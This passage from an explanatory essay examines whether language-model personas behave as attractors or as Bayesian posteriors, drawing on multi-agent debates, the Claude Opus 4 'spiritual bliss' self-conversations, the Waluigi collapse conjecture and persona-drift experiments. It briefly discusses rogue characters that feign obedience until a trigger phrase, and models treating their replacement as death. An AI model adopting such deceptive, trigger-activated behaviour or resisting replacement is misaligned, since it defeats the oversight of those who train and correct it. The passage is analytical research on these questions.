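Other checks give weaker support for separate regions. Ko and Geiping computed a silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when points lie closer to their own group than to the nearest other group. Grouping the final replies by model gave 0.066, which is small, but random relabelling hardly ever produced a score that high. Grouping them by topic gave a negative score, but this is weak evidence against grouping by topic, because subtracting each topic's average had already removed most of the differences between topics.

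The controls are more convincing. When both copies had the neutral role of "discussant", their conversations still moved toward regions typical of the model, so the instruction to argue was not the cause. Some debates were also repeated with three different random seeds, which change the sampled tokens, and they reached similar regions, so the results are unlikely to be an accident of one run.

It is doubtful that the conversations had settled by turn 20. Between the first and last turns, the spread across topics shrank for three models and grew for the other five, by a factor of 2.6 for Claude Opus. The conversations were also still moving away from their original topics. An attractor can be a wide region, so a growing spread doesn't rule one out, but it does mean that conversations with different starting points moved apart instead of converging.

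When Ko and Geiping paired different models, some moved toward their partners more than others. On their scale, 0 means that a model ends where it does when talking to itself, and 1 means that it ends where its partner does when talking to itself. Claude Haiku averaged 0.27 and Nemotron 0.59. GPT-4.1 nano had the highest value, 0.67, but with only one partner. When Claude Haiku and Nemotron debated each other, Nemotron moved much further toward Claude Haiku than Claude Haiku did toward Nemotron. Across all pairings, the two models' final replies were on average 24% closer together than when each model talked to itself.

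The shift was visible in the models' writing. Claude Haiku often comments on its own conversations. In a debate about banning phones in schools, it asked whether the two sides had tested their agreement or were only reinforcing it, and Gemini Flash Lite soon began making similar comments. In another debate, Gemini Flash Lite and GPT-4o mini ended up exchanging compliments and hardly arguing.

In the equation, a partner would act like steady pressure h, which shifts the resting point without removing it. A model with a stronger restoring force would move less under the same pressure. But Bayesian updating predicts the same result if the partner's text counts as evidence about the kind of conversation and Claude Haiku starts from a stronger prior. Because the partner stayed until the end, the debates don't show whether Nemotron would have gone back to its usual style afterwards.

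### The "spiritual bliss" endings

The best-known example of an attractor comes from the system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's behaviour and risks that Anthropic published at its release in 2025. Researchers had two copies of the model talk to each other, with little instruction except that they were free to do as they liked. In 90% to 100% of conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness and their own existence. They went on to thank each other profusely, and by turn 30 most conversations included talk of cosmic unity, Sanskrit, emoji or blank space meant as silence.

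In a set of 200 of these conversations, the word "consciousness" appeared in every one, on average 96 times. One conversation contained 2,725 spiral emoji. Ko and Geiping's figure of more than 90% for the whole progression seems too high, because Anthropic reports that range only for the early turn to philosophy.

Two copies of one model with nothing to do might drift the same way only because that starting point is unusual. Anthropic's automated safety tests are better evidence because another model played a user and gave Claude Opus 4 specific tasks or roles, some of them harmful. About 13% of these conversations still reached the blissful state within 50 turns, including one that began with plans for a criminal network and ended in short Buddhist phrases. So conversations could reach the state from very different starting points, although most did not within 50 turns.

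The endings also depended on the rules of the conversation. When Anthropic let the copies stop at any point, they stopped after about seven turns, usually after the philosophy and the thanks but before the spiritual part. Ending the conversation is an absorbing state, because no turns can follow it.

Training also changed the state in which conversations ended. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), Anthropic compared several of its models, using 200 conversations of 30 turns for each. The blissful ending occurred in 32% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4.1 and in none between copies of models from the 4.5 generation on. Claude Opus 4.6's conversations ended in exchanges of single emoji 57% of the time. In 55% of Claude Mythos Preview's conversations, the copies ended up talking coherently but in circles about being unable to finish.

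These results fit the view that each model has its own typical destinations, and they count against the idea that language models in general drift toward mysticism. Each destination could be an attractor or simply the kind of text that the model's priors make likely in an aimless conversation.

### Ending in the same place and coming back to it

Conversations that end in the same place show convergence, but testing whether they return there requires disturbing them. Marbles rolled down identical chutes onto a flat table will all stop near the same spot. If someone then moves one ten centimetres to the left, it will stay there, whereas in a bowl it would roll back.

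Several processes could produce the convergence found by Anthropic and by Ko and Geiping. The conversations may have moved into a basin and settled there. They may have started from similar text and drifted in the same direction without approaching a stable state. Or each reply may have been evidence for a particular kind of conversation, shifting the probabilities the same way each time. The 13% figure is informative because starting from more varied openings helps to rule out the second possibility, but it doesn't distinguish the first from the third.

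Disturbing a conversation would help to distinguish the two explanations. One could wait until two copies of Claude Opus 4 were exchanging spirals, insert several turns about repairing a bicycle, and then let the copies continue. Undisturbed conversations would be needed for comparison, because noise makes any two runs differ. In the debates, one could replace Nemotron's partner with another copy of Nemotron halfway through and see whether Nemotron returned to its old style.

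Even then, a return to the earlier state might not show that it is an attractor, because the text from before the insertion normally stays in the context. If the conversation goes back to spirals, the copies may be responding to the spirals they can still see, as a Bayesian predictor would. Removing that earlier text would test more fairly whether the state attracts by itself. Kaplanski's loops, which dropped old text as they went, are closer to this design than either the debates or the blissful conversations.

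### Many stable self-images

Some researchers object to persona selection for a different reason. They argue that a model has some idea of what it is and evidence about its own past behaviour, and can reflect on both. People also infer things about themselves, but few would describe growing up as narrowing down a fixed list of possible personalities. On this view, a model can revise its self-image, and that self-image in turn affects how it behaves.

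In this account, a self-image is stable if it survives reflection. A language model could identify with its parameters, a character, a single conversation, or a whole line of successive models. Each of these identities can be coherent, and each leads to different behaviour. A model that identifies with its parameters might treat replacement by a newer version as death, whereas one that identifies with the line of models might treat it as growing older. The researchers expect many self-images to be stable and many others to be unstable, with the unstable ones being contradictory or too vague. They count a humanlike identity as unstable, since it doesn't fit well with being a program that people can copy, pause and rewind.

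*The Artificial Self*, the 2026 paper that set out this view, includes an experiment on it. Models received an identity in their system prompt and then rated how much they would like to switch to others. They consistently gave low ratings to a version of the "parameters" identity that contained contradictions, as we would expect if contradictory self-images were unstable.

A follow-up, *incoherent ai identities can also be stable*, tested five models with contradictory versions of six identities and varied which options they saw together. The models still rated every coherent identity higher on average than its contradictory version. But a model that already had a contradictory identity gave that identity the highest average rating in 36 of 48 combinations of identity and options.

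Much of this came from GPT-4o and Grok 4.3, which in every case preferred the identity they had been given. Grok 4.3 often justified its choice by saying that the option matched its system prompt, and criticised contradictions in other identities while overlooking those in its own. Claude Opus 4.6 usually noticed the contradictions in its assigned identity. Sometimes it rejected the identity, and sometimes it kept the rest of it, arguing that the contradictions reflected real uncertainty or that someone had planted them as a test. Coherence seems to help an identity persist, but a model can also hold on to an incoherent one.

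These ratings do not yet show attractors. The researchers ran each combination many times, but a model gave its ratings only once per conversation. They did not track its self-image over a longer conversation or try to shift it to see whether it returned. A preference for the identity in the system prompt is also easy to explain in Bayesian terms, because the system prompt is strong evidence about who is supposed to be answering.

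The objection is strongest against the plain Bayesian model, which has a short, fixed list of characters. A more flexible version could allow endless combinations of traits, including self-images that nobody had listed in advance. It would have more trouble explaining a self-image that moved in a consistent direction through reflection alone. To test for this, one could give a model a contradictory description of itself, let it think at length without new information, and repeat this with many different starting descriptions. An ideal Bayesian predictor's own reflections shouldn't, on average, shift the probabilities toward any particular identity, so if the descriptions keep moving toward the same few self-images, the model is doing more than selecting among characters on the evidence.

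## What happens when a model reads its own output as evidence

A chatbot's replies go back into its context, so in the Bayesian explanation each reply becomes evidence about which character is writing the next one. A rude reply makes a rude character more probable, which makes another rude reply more probable, and after a few rounds the conversation is stuck. Nardo's conjecture about rogue characters relies on this kind of feedback. Under Bayes's rule, however, the feedback doesn't pull conversations toward any particular character, so it doesn't create attractors unless one also assumes that characters can change.

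### Why rogue characters might take over

*The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* claims that training a model to have a trait makes the opposite trait easier to bring out, which is the Waluigi effect proper. It separately claims that characters with the opposite trait are attractors. A later post, *thoughts on the waluigi effect*, calls this second claim the Waluigi Collapse Conjecture.

Nardo supports the conjecture with the example of Bob and the croissants, in which one rebellious line permanently rules out the sincere character, but no obedient line rules out the rogue one. Because Bob's lines come from a mixture of the two characters, a rebellious line is somewhat likely at every step. Nardo concluded that any sufficiently long conversation will collapse into the rogue character.

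Several readers objected in the comments below the post that a rogue line with a permanent effect need not appear eventually, even if it has some chance of appearing at every step, because that chance falls over time. Each obedient line makes the sincere character a little more probable, and so makes a rogue line less likely at the next step. One commenter supported this with an example of two sources of random digits, which is simple enough to work through completely.

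### Two coins

Suppose a string of 0s and 1s comes either from a fair coin or from a coin that always lands on 0, each with a prior probability of 1/2. The all-zeros coin stands for the sincere character, who never misbehaves, and the fair coin for the rogue one, who misbehaves half the time. A perfect Bayesian predictor then generates the string itself, drawing each digit from the mixture of the two coins and then treating that digit as evidence.

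The first digit is a 0 with probability 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4. A 0 raises the probability of the all-zeros coin to (1/2) / (3/4) = 2/3. A 1 has probability 1/4 and lowers the probability of the all-zeros coin to 0. The average of the updated probabilities is 3/4 × 2/3 + 1/4 × 0 = 1/2, the same as the starting probability.

The same thing happens with any set of characters. Let P(c) be the probability of character c before a reply, and P(x) the model's probability of writing reply x. After that reply, Bayes's rule changes the probability of c to P(c) × P(x | c) / P(x). Averaging over all possible replies, with each weighted by its chance of appearing, gives

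Σ P(x) × P(c) × P(x | c) / P(x) = P(c) × Σ P(x | c) = P(c)

P(x) cancels, and the probabilities that character c gives to all possible replies add up to 1. The posterior is therefore a martingale.

The cancellation works only if the model samples the text from its own predictions. A user's messages aren't sampled this way, so they can push the posterior steadily in one direction. A temperature of zero also prevents the cancellation, because the program always picks the most likely token. In this example that token is always 0, so every run ends with the all-zeros coin. A chatbot running at a low temperature might therefore drift toward whichever character writes more predictable text.

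At normal temperature, the runs divide as follows:

| Digits written | Chance that all of them are 0 | Probability of the all-zeros coin in that case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% |
| 1 | 75% | 66.7% |
| 2 | 62.5% | 80% |
| 3 | 56.3% | 88.9% |
| 5 | 51.6% | 97.0% |
| 10 | 50.05% | 99.9% |

The two percentages in each row multiply to 50%. In half of all runs a 1 never appears, and the all-zeros coin becomes practically certain. In the other half a 1 appears, usually early, and permanently rules out the all-zeros coin. So every run settles on one coin, although nothing pulls it toward either. The results are the same as if someone had picked a coin at the start and kept tossing it. Settling alone therefore doesn't show that a character is an attractor, even when copies of a model talk to each other until they reach a typical ending.

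Nardo's argument goes wrong because the chance of a 1 falls as zeros accumulate. As long as no 1 has appeared, it drops from 1/4 to 1/6, 1/10 and 1/18, and the total chance of ever seeing a 1 never exceeds 50%. If it stayed at 1/4, 94% of runs would contain a 1 within ten digits. Nardo linked the conjecture to a real asymmetry in the Kullback–Leibler divergence. When the fair coin produces the digits, the average evidence against the all-zeros coin is infinite, because a single 1 rules it out. When the all-zeros coin produces them, each digit adds only log 2, or 0.69, against the fair coin. But this is a difference in how fast the evidence accumulates. Sudden losses for the sincere character are rare, slow gains are common, and on average they balance.

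Nardo conceded in the comments that the original argument was "sloppy". Its weak premise is that the sincere character does nothing that would be unlikely from the rogue one. This holds for a single line but not for a long run of them. For example, a coin that always gives 0 is certain to produce ten 0s in a row, while a fair coin has a 1 in 1,024 chance of doing so.

The martingale property also limits how often a conversation can go wrong by itself. If a rogue character starts with a probability of 1%, that probability can reach 50% in at most 2% of conversations, because a larger share would raise the average probability above 1%.

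When a model reads its own output as evidence, most conversations can recover from a disturbance without any restoring force. Suppose a disturbance lowers the Assistant's probability from 99% to 60%, and the model then continues on its own. If its replies eventually reveal which character is writing, 60% of conversations will return to the Assistant and 40% will settle on its rival. Recoveries are evidence of a restoring force only if their share exceeds the Assistant's posterior probability at the end of the disturbance. One could estimate that probability from the model's first replies afterwards.

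### What a limited context changes

The proof assumes that the model can see everything it has written. Some commenters defended Nardo's conclusion by arguing that it can't. Suppose the predictor sees only the last ten digits, and the rogue coin, once it has produced a 1, produces only 1s. After ten 0s, the rogue coin's probability is 1/1025. It can't fall further, because each new 0 pushes an old one out of view. The next digit therefore always has at least a 1 in 2,050 chance of being a 1. A 1 eventually appears, after about 2,050 digits on average, and from then on the predictor always has a 1 in view.

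Nardo built a similar model in a follow-up post, *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)*. The model has a friendly token, an unfriendly token and a rogue character who keeps writing the unfriendly token for as long as the context contains any. The context eventually contains only unfriendly tokens, whatever the starting text. The post also gives an example of a predictable change in the posterior. If a full context begins with a 3 and otherwise contains only 0s and 1s, the 3 is evidence against a writer of random 0s and 1s. The 3 is the next token to drop out, so that writer's probability should rise.

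A limited context hardly matters in practice for a character who slips as often as the fair coin. The average wait for a slip is about 2,050 digits when ten digits are visible and 2.1 million when 20 are. A limited context matters more when slips are rarer. Suppose the rogue character starts at even odds and slips in 1% of replies, and the context holds 200 replies. After 200 clean replies, his probability is still 12%, and the average wait for a slip from then on is about 850 replies.

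This doesn't fit the cases that inspired the conjecture very well. One commenter recalled chatbots turning rogue sooner than forgetting alone would explain, and another suspected that people had picked out the most dramatic examples. Nardo also withdrew the claim that the collapse is inevitable, because a conversation may first get stuck in another way, such as repeating a single word forever. In the same discussion, Nardo wondered whether "attractor" was the right word. Nardo meant that the sincere character can gain only slowly and reversibly, while the rogue one can take over in a single token and stay.

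### Rogue characters who never slip

According to another comment, post-training should make characters who misbehave half the time very improbable, because their misbehaviour shows up during training. Characters who are better at pretending, and behave perfectly until they meet a certain phrase, could survive it, and each might have a different trigger phrase.

Before the trigger phrase appears, a character that is only pretending to be obedient is as likely to give an obedient reply as a sincere one. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and good behaviour isn't evidence for either character. If the pretender starts at a probability of 1%, it is still at 1% after a thousand friendly replies. When the phrase appears, there is a 1% chance that the model responds to it, and that response immediately rules out the sincere character. The posterior is still a martingale, so long conversations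 don't make the pretender more probable, but they don't protect against it either.

### Letting the characters change

In the examples so far, a character may hide his nature but never changes it. One commenter asked why a model's predictions should come from characters who behave the same way forever. Others pointed out that fiction has many friends who turn out to be traitors and some villains who reform. Training on such text should lead a model to predict that characters sometimes change.

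Suppose that on every turn the Assistant has a 2% chance of turning rogue, and the rogue character has a 10% chance of turning back. These rates are only for illustration. Before the next reply counts as evidence, the rogue character's probability becomes

new probability = 0.90 × old probability + 0.02 × (1 − old probability)

It stays the same only at 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.10) = 1/6, or about 17%. From any other value, it moves 12% of the remaining distance toward 1/6 on each turn. The next table assumes uninformative turns, in which both characters are equally likely to produce the text.

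| Uninformative turns | Rogue character starts at 90% | Starts at 1% | Starts at 1%, with no way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 81% | 3% | 3% |
| 5 | 55% | 8% | 11% |
| 10 | 37% | 12% | 19% |
| 20 | 22% | 15% | 34% |
| 30 | 18% | 16% | 46% |

The first two columns of probabilities show a restoring force. The rogue character's probability falls from 90% to 37% in ten turns, even though no new text favours the Assistant.

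The last column shows Nardo's conjecture in Bayesian form. If rogue characters never reform, the probability of a rogue character reaches 87% after 100 turns and then approaches certainty. The conjecture is then that models learn from text that good characters keep turning bad and bad ones never reform. If models learn that bad characters reform at even a modest rate, the conjecture is false.

Training could also change these rates. One commenter proposed training models on many conversations in which the chatbot never turns rogue and corrects its small slips, and expected this to give the chatbot character a deep basin. If the chance of turning rogue were 0.1% per turn and the chance of turning back were 50%, the probability that the character is rogue would fall from 90% to below 1% within seven uninformative turns. A Bayesian predictor with these rates would behave much as if the Assistant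 were an attractor.

This is consistent with the martingale proof, which concerns an unknown that stays fixed. Here the unknown is who is writing now, which can change from turn to turn. If one instead treated a whole sequence of writers, such as "Assistant until turn 40, then rogue", as a single character, the probability of each such character would again be a martingale. *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)* raises the related difficulty that one can split a language model's predictions into hypothetical writers in many ways, including as a single writer who is the model itself. So whether a Bayesian model includes a pull depends partly on what one counts as a character.

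In log odds, the rule for changing characters is

log odds now = log [(0.90 × odds + 0.02) / (0.10 × odds + 0.98)] + log likelihood ratio of the new reply

where "odds" means the rogue character's odds on the previous turn. The researchers Christopher Glaze, Joseph Kable and Joshua Gold published this rule in 2015, with equal rates in both directions, as the best way to accumulate evidence in an environment that changes unpredictably. It has two effects on old evidence. Weak evidence gradually leaks away. Strong evidence runs into a limit, because however long the history, the log odds carried over from it can't exceed 2.20 or fall below −3.89.

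The limit greatly reduces how much a long history protects a character. In the example with curt and friendly replies, after twenty friendly replies it took seventeen curt ones to make the rogue character more probable than the Assistant. If characters can change, three are enough, and a longer friendly opening doesn't raise that number. So if a persona is no harder to dislodge after a hundred turns than after twenty, that counts against the assumption that characters are fixed, but not against Bayesian updating in general.

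The equation with two attractors still differs in having a border beyond which a conversation settles as the rogue character, whereas here the probability returns toward 17% from any distance if the turns are uninformative. Individual conversations can still look as though they had two stable states, because the model's own replies are rarely uninformative. After a switch to the rogue character, the model will typically write as him for about ten turns and then change back abruptly. The posterior averaged over many conversations would still fall smoothly from 90% to 37% in ten turns, so an experimenter who looked only at averages could mistake a series of sudden switches for a gradual return.

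### How closely real models follow the rule

Falck and colleagues checked whether models' predictions stayed the same on average and whether changes in the continuation were related to what the model had just written. They ran a perfect Bayesian predictor through the same procedure to show how much variation to expect by chance. They call a failure an "introspective hallucination" because the model's predictions change on average after it reads only its own output.

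Coin tosses were the easiest case. In another test, the models saw 100 numbers drawn from a bell curve centered on −1 and produced 50 more. GPT-3.5 passed, and every other model in that test clearly failed. A third test used descriptions of 80 invented patients, in which 70% of those with a certain symptom had a disease, compared with 30% of those without it. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both departed from the Bayesian predictor over the next 40 patients.

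In the coin experiments, the largest GPT-3 model did better than GPT-3.5, which did better than GPT-4. Falck and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may explain this. That would matter for personas, because chatbots are also instruction-tuned. But the evidence is weak, since it comes from only three models, which also differ in other ways.

These failures rule out a predictor that treats the source of the data as fixed, but not one that treats it as changing. A predictor following the rule of Glaze, Kable and Gold would fail the same tests, because its predictions for distant steps move toward a resting value. Falck and colleagues restrict their conclusion to data whose order doesn't matter, which excludes conversations.

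*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) directly tests how small open models such as Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B respond to change. Before seeing any tosses, every model favoured heads. Telling the pretrained models how often the coin landed on heads hardly helped, and they still gave heads a probability of roughly 60% to 80%. Instruction-tuned models made somewhat better use of the description. Example tosses helped much more. Three improved the predictions considerably, although even a hundred didn't make them exact.

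Gupta and colleagues then changed the coin halfway through 100 tosses, from 75% heads to 25%. A predictor that weighs all tosses equally would end up assigning heads a probability of about 50%. To allow for forgetting, they multiplied the running counts of heads and tails by a factor γ before adding each new toss. When γ is 1, all tosses count equally. When it is 0.9, a toss from ten tosses ago counts about 35% as much as a new one. Equal weighting did not explain the models' predictions, but values of γ below 1 fitted them almost perfectly in some cases. This is an order effect, and it is sensible if sources can change. Part of the improvement is expected, however, because the fitted version has an extra adjustable parameter.

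Forgetting by multiplying both counts by 0.9 leaves the ratio between them unchanged, so an uninformative turn would not move the estimate but would make it easier to change later. In the model with changing characters, by contrast, the same turn moves the probability back toward 17%. The coin experiment supports giving recent evidence more weight, but testing whether predictions also drift back by themselves would require a stretch of irrelevant text between the tosses.

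*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) delivered the evidence one turn at a time, as in a conversation. It tested seven open models from 2024, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, on 100 tosses of coins that landed on heads 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. The predictions usually moved in the right direction, but by the wrong amount. Smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, while larger ones often went too far toward 0% or 100%. The smaller models' predictions could also change noticeably when the same tosses arrived in a single prompt.

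Errors of this kind can make a predictor drift where an ideal one would not. Suppose the predictor in the two-coin example gives each digit half its proper weight in log odds. A 0 then raises the all-zeros coin to 59% instead of 67%, and a 1 still rules it out. In the long run, 71% of runs end with the rogue coin instead of 50%. With double weight, only 35% do. This fits a commenter's suggestion that Nardo might be right about imperfect predictors, because many small pieces of evidence are harder to keep track of than one large piece. If the errors found by Samanta and colleagues carried over to characters, smaller models would collapse into pretenders more often than larger ones. It is doubtful that they do, because estimating a coin's bias is a different task from recognising a character.

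In another task, the models saw up to 50 film ratings from a user who belonged to one of four types, and had to predict the user's rating of another film. Larger models were better at identifying the type, but this did not reliably improve their predictions. Similarly, a model could identify the right character for a persona and still give the wrong reply.

The experiment closest to a model reading its own output used posts from a forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute. The models either read a post in instalments or discussed it with a simulated user as it unfolded. They leaned toward the user's side more when they took part in the discussion than when they only read the same facts. An ideal predictor's own comments shouldn't change its verdict, because they add no facts about the dispute. However, the experiment doesn't show that the comments caused the shift,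 since sycophancy toward the user would produce the same bias. One could separate these explanations by replacing the model's comments with someone else's and comparing the verdicts.

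## Whether characters recover after a disturbance

The explanations differ most in what they predict after a disturbance to a conversation ends. Suppose a user's messages raise the probability of the rogue character from 1% to 40%. The messages stay in the context, and the turns that follow are uninformative.

If characters are fixed, the probability stays at 40% until new text favours the Assistant or the user's messages drop out of the context. If characters can change, at the previous section's illustrative rates, it falls to 23% after ten turns and 18% after twenty, even with the messages still in the context. An attractor also brings the conversation back without help, and does so fully, but only if the disturbance did not push it as far as the border between the basins.

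| | Fixed characters | Changing characters | Two attractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate push, still visible | No return | Partial return at a steady rate | Full return |
| Strong push, still visible | No return | Partial return at the same rate | No return |
| Strong push, later removed from the context | Return | Return | No return |

The last row assumes that the push leaves nothing else in the context. In a real conversation, the model's replies to the push stay in the context and may keep the rogue character probable after the user's messages are gone. Even with fixed characters, about 60% of these conversations would end with the Assistant by chance, so only a recovery rate above that would be evidence of a restoring force.

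### Text inserted into a running loop

Kaplanski's experiment comes closest to directly measuring whether a model returns to its earlier behavior after a disturbance. In each 30-step run, gpt-4o-mini repeatedly extended its own text by up to 120 tokens. At step 15, Kaplanski inserted text from a late stage of another run, so that the insertion would read like a plausible continuation. Kaplanski classified what a run was producing by embedding its last 4,000 characters and assigning the embedding to one of twelve clusters of similar texts.

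Runs differed a great deal by chance. Two undisturbed runs from the same starting text ended in different clusters about 35% of the time. After an insertion of 400 tokens, or about 300 words, 67% of runs ended in a different cluster from an undisturbed partner, only 32 percentage points more. The share passed 50% at about 40 tokens, but that is only about 15 points above the rate for undisturbed runs. In a smaller experiment, off-topic paragraphs had no clear effect, with 22% to 26% of runs ending in a different cluster. So inserted text apparently changes where a run ends only if it resembles another way of continuing, as one would expect if it works as evidence.

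A stricter measure counts a run as having escaped only if it changed cluster at the insertion and was outside its original cluster at the end. When the loop kept only its latest 12,000 characters, Kaplanski puts lasting escape at about 36% for 400 tokens. That figure can't be right, because only 69 of the 200 runs (34.5%) changed cluster at the insertion. Of those, 13 came back, which leaves 28%. When the loop kept its full history, escape passed 50% near 400 tokens and levelled off at 75% to 80%. The last column of this table follows from the two before it:

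| Tokens inserted (full history) | Changed cluster at the insertion | Outside the original cluster at the end | Share of changed runs that were back at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 41% | 31% | 24% |
| 400 | 68% | 53% | 22% |
| 600 | 85% | 69% | 19% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 69% | 23% |
| 1,500 | 94% | 79% | 16% |
| 2,000 | 96% | 74% | 23% |
| 3,000 | 96% | 78% | 19% |

About a fifth of the runs that changed cluster were back in their original cluster at the end, whatever the dose. An attractor should pull most runs back after a small push and few after a large one. A plain posterior also predicts fewer returns as the contrary evidence grows. The similar return rate across doses may reflect runs wandering between neighbouring clusters, but this is hard to tell because the reported results don't include how often undisturbed runs leave their own cluster between steps 14 and 29.

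### Does the disturbance have to stay visible?

Kaplanski attributes the difference between the two loops to memory. In the limited loop, the inserted text drops out of the context after 10 to 15 steps, and the model returns to its usual kind of text. With full history, the inserted text stays in the context and continues to affect the output. If that is right, it favours accumulated evidence, because a pull toward the original state should work whether or not the inserted text is still in the context.

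The counts don't support this reading very well. At 400 tokens, 34.5% of runs in the limited loop changed cluster at the insertion, compared with 68% in the full-history loop. Forgetting can't explain the difference, because the limited loop had dropped little or nothing by then, and the measurement covers only the last 4,000 characters anyway. After the insertion, the runs that had changed cluster behaved almost the same in both loops. In the limited loop, 46% stayed in the new cluster, 19% returned and 35% moved to a third, compared with 43%, 22% and 35% with full history.

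The most likely cause is the clustering, since the procedure seems to redraw the boundaries for each experiment. With a different clustering method, 68.5% of the limited loop's runs changed cluster at the insertion.

A smaller comparison within one experiment is more convincing. In one condition, the inserted text stayed in the transcript. In the other, the loop removed it after the model had seen it for one step, and kept only the model's reply. When the inserted text was 200 tokens long, 70% of runs in the first condition ended in a different cluster from their undisturbed partner, compared with 36% in the second, which is about the rate expected by chance. With 80 tokens the gap was smaller, 54% against 40%, and each condition had only 50 runs.

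This result fits the Bayesian account of accumulated evidence, because the inserted text had a much larger effect when the model could keep reading it. Attractor dynamics could also explain the result if visible text acts as steady pressure, like h in the equation with two attractors. But that pressure would have to depend on everything the model can see, which would make the attractor model much more like a Bayesian posterior.

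Runs showed little sign of recovering with time. When the insertion came at step 5, 15 or 25, the share of runs ending in a different cluster from their partner was 60%, 54% and 62% respectively, although the earliest group had 24 steps in which to recover and the latest only four. In the limited loop, the earliest insertion would have dropped out of the context before the end, so the text the model wrote under its influence presumably carried the change forward. With 50 runs per group, a modest recovery could have gone unnoticed.

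Kaplanski also let the full-history runs with the three largest insertions continue to step 79. The share of runs that had changed cluster and were still in the new one rose from 51% to 53% for insertions of 1,500 tokens, from 31% to 46% for 2,000 and from 40% to 46% for 3,000. If characters changed as quickly as in the earlier illustration, the 50 extra steps would have erased almost all of the effect, though slower rates remain possible. The result is also consistent with two attractors, because a large disturbance should leave a run in the second basin.

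### Varied and repeated insertions

A single output was too short for insertions of 1,500 tokens or more, so these combined passages from several different runs. As a check, Kaplanski also repeated one passage to reach the same length. The rate of lasting escape was 54% to 58% with the repeated passage, compared with 74% to 79% with the combined passages.

Evidence accumulation explains this naturally. Once a model has read a passage, an exact copy is easy to predict whatever kind of writer produced it. The copy's likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and it adds little evidence about the writer, whereas six different passages can each add some. Counting tokens therefore overstates how much evidence a repetitive insertion contains. Kaplanski suggests instead that repetition gives the model a clearer signal from which to recover, though the two explanations may be equivalent.

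Most of the extra escapes with varied insertions ended in a third cluster, rather than the one the runs had entered at the insertion. The share of runs that ended in the cluster entered at the insertion was nearly the same for both kinds of text, for example 32% for each at 2,000 tokens. Passages from different sources may all be evidence that the old kind of text is over, but point to different replacements.

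All these results concern kinds of text, and it is uncertain how far they apply to personas. When a separate model described the clusters without knowing their labels, those in the continuation loops differed mainly in register. Some were sentimental narrative and others resembled policy papers or technical tutorials, but one character can write in all of them. Density-based clustering found only one or two large groups in these loops, so some moves between the twelve clusters may have stayed within a single region.

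### Does drift that levels off show a restoring force?

*Drift No More?* makes the most explicit claim that something pulls conversations back after they drift. Models rewrote a passage over eight turns under fixed rules, including three bullet points and a formal academic tone, while the user asked for conflicting changes, such as a personal anecdote. The paper measured drift, D, as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a model's next-token probabilities and those of GPT-4.1, which served as the reference for keeping to the goal. D fluctuated but did not keep growing.

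To look for a restoring force, the researchers fitted a straight line relating each change in drift to its current level:

D(t+1) − D(t) = a + b × D(t)

A negative b means that high values tend to fall and low ones to rise. The line crosses zero at −a/b, which is the estimated equilibrium. Reminders of the original rules lowered this estimate from 20.4 to 17.6 for Llama-3.1-8B but raised it from 14.8 to 15.7 for Llama-3.1-70B.

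A negative slope is much weaker evidence than it appears. Someone who rolls a six on a die will usually roll lower next time, and someone who rolls a one will usually roll higher, although nothing pulls the die toward 3.5. This is regression to the mean. If D is a constant m plus independent noise, then

D(t+1) − D(t) = m + new noise − D(t)

so the slope is exactly −1 and the "equilibrium" is just the average. The change varies twice as much as the level, measured by variance, because it contains two independent pieces of noise. The correlation between change and level is therefore −1/√2, or about −0.71, and the line explains half of the variance.

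Several of the published fits look much like this. The last column of the table is 1 + b, the fraction of a deviation from equilibrium that remains one turn later. A negative fraction means that the next value overshoots equilibrium.

| Model | Reminders | Slope b | Share of variance explained | Equilibrium | Deviation left after one turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | No | −0.96 | 49% | 1.8 | 0.04 |
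| GPT-4.1 | Yes | −1.25 | 63% | 0.6 | −0.25 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | No | −1.05 | 49% | 14.8 | −0.05 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Yes | −1.01 | 28% | 15.7 | −0.01 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | −1.43 | 72% | 20.4 | −0.43 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | −2.44 | 54% | 17.6 | −1.44 |

A gradual return would give a slope between 0 and −1. The theoretical bound in *Drift No More?* also assumes a slope in this range. Only the first of the six fits falls within it, and that fit is barely distinguishable from pure noise. The 17.6 for Llama-3.1-8B comes from a slope of −2.44. Taken literally, this slope would make the equilibrium unstable, with deviations growing each turn: +1 would become −1.44, then +2.09, then −3.01.

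Each line also seems to be fitted to only seven points, the changes between eight turns, since all the published rank correlations are values that seven points can produce. With so few points, even a random walk, which has no restoring force, usually gives a negative slope.

The measured drift stayed within bounds over eight turns. But a posterior also levels off once one character is nearly certain, so bounded drift doesn't favour the attractor explanation. In a second set of experiments, models played customers of a shop or an airline. Reminders of their goals reduced the average divergence by 6% to 12% and raised another model's ratings of how well they kept to those goals by 0.5 to 0.7 points on a five-point scale. Reminders seem to help, but each reminder adds text in favour of the original goal, so every explanation predicts an improvement.

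Random assignment would avoid the problem with the slope. One could insert a disturbance at turn 4 in a random half of the conversations and track the difference between the two groups' averages. Ordinary noise affects both groups equally, so a shrinking difference would indicate real recovery.

### Tests with actual personas

*Noise-Driven Persona Formation in Reflexive Neural Language Generation* (Shigemura, 2025) describes personas that pass through "collapse" and then return to a "static" phase. The study deserves almost no weight as evidence of recovery because its design can't test it. It uses strings of random characters to start a persona, not to disturb an established one. The procedure also gives more influence to outputs that match the starting pattern, which builds in a tendency to return. Shigemura worked alone with consumer chat services and defined both the phases and the scores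 behind them.

Several better studies show what happens to a persona when nothing keeps reinforcing it. *ANIMASK* (2026) examines role play in simulated story worlds. Six models given a written description of the character in the prompt stayed in character for the whole story, averaging between 87 and 96 out of 100 for the character's knowledge, relations and traits. Without the description, a model at first inferred the character from the world and earlier scenes, but its text matched the character less and less as the story grew longer.

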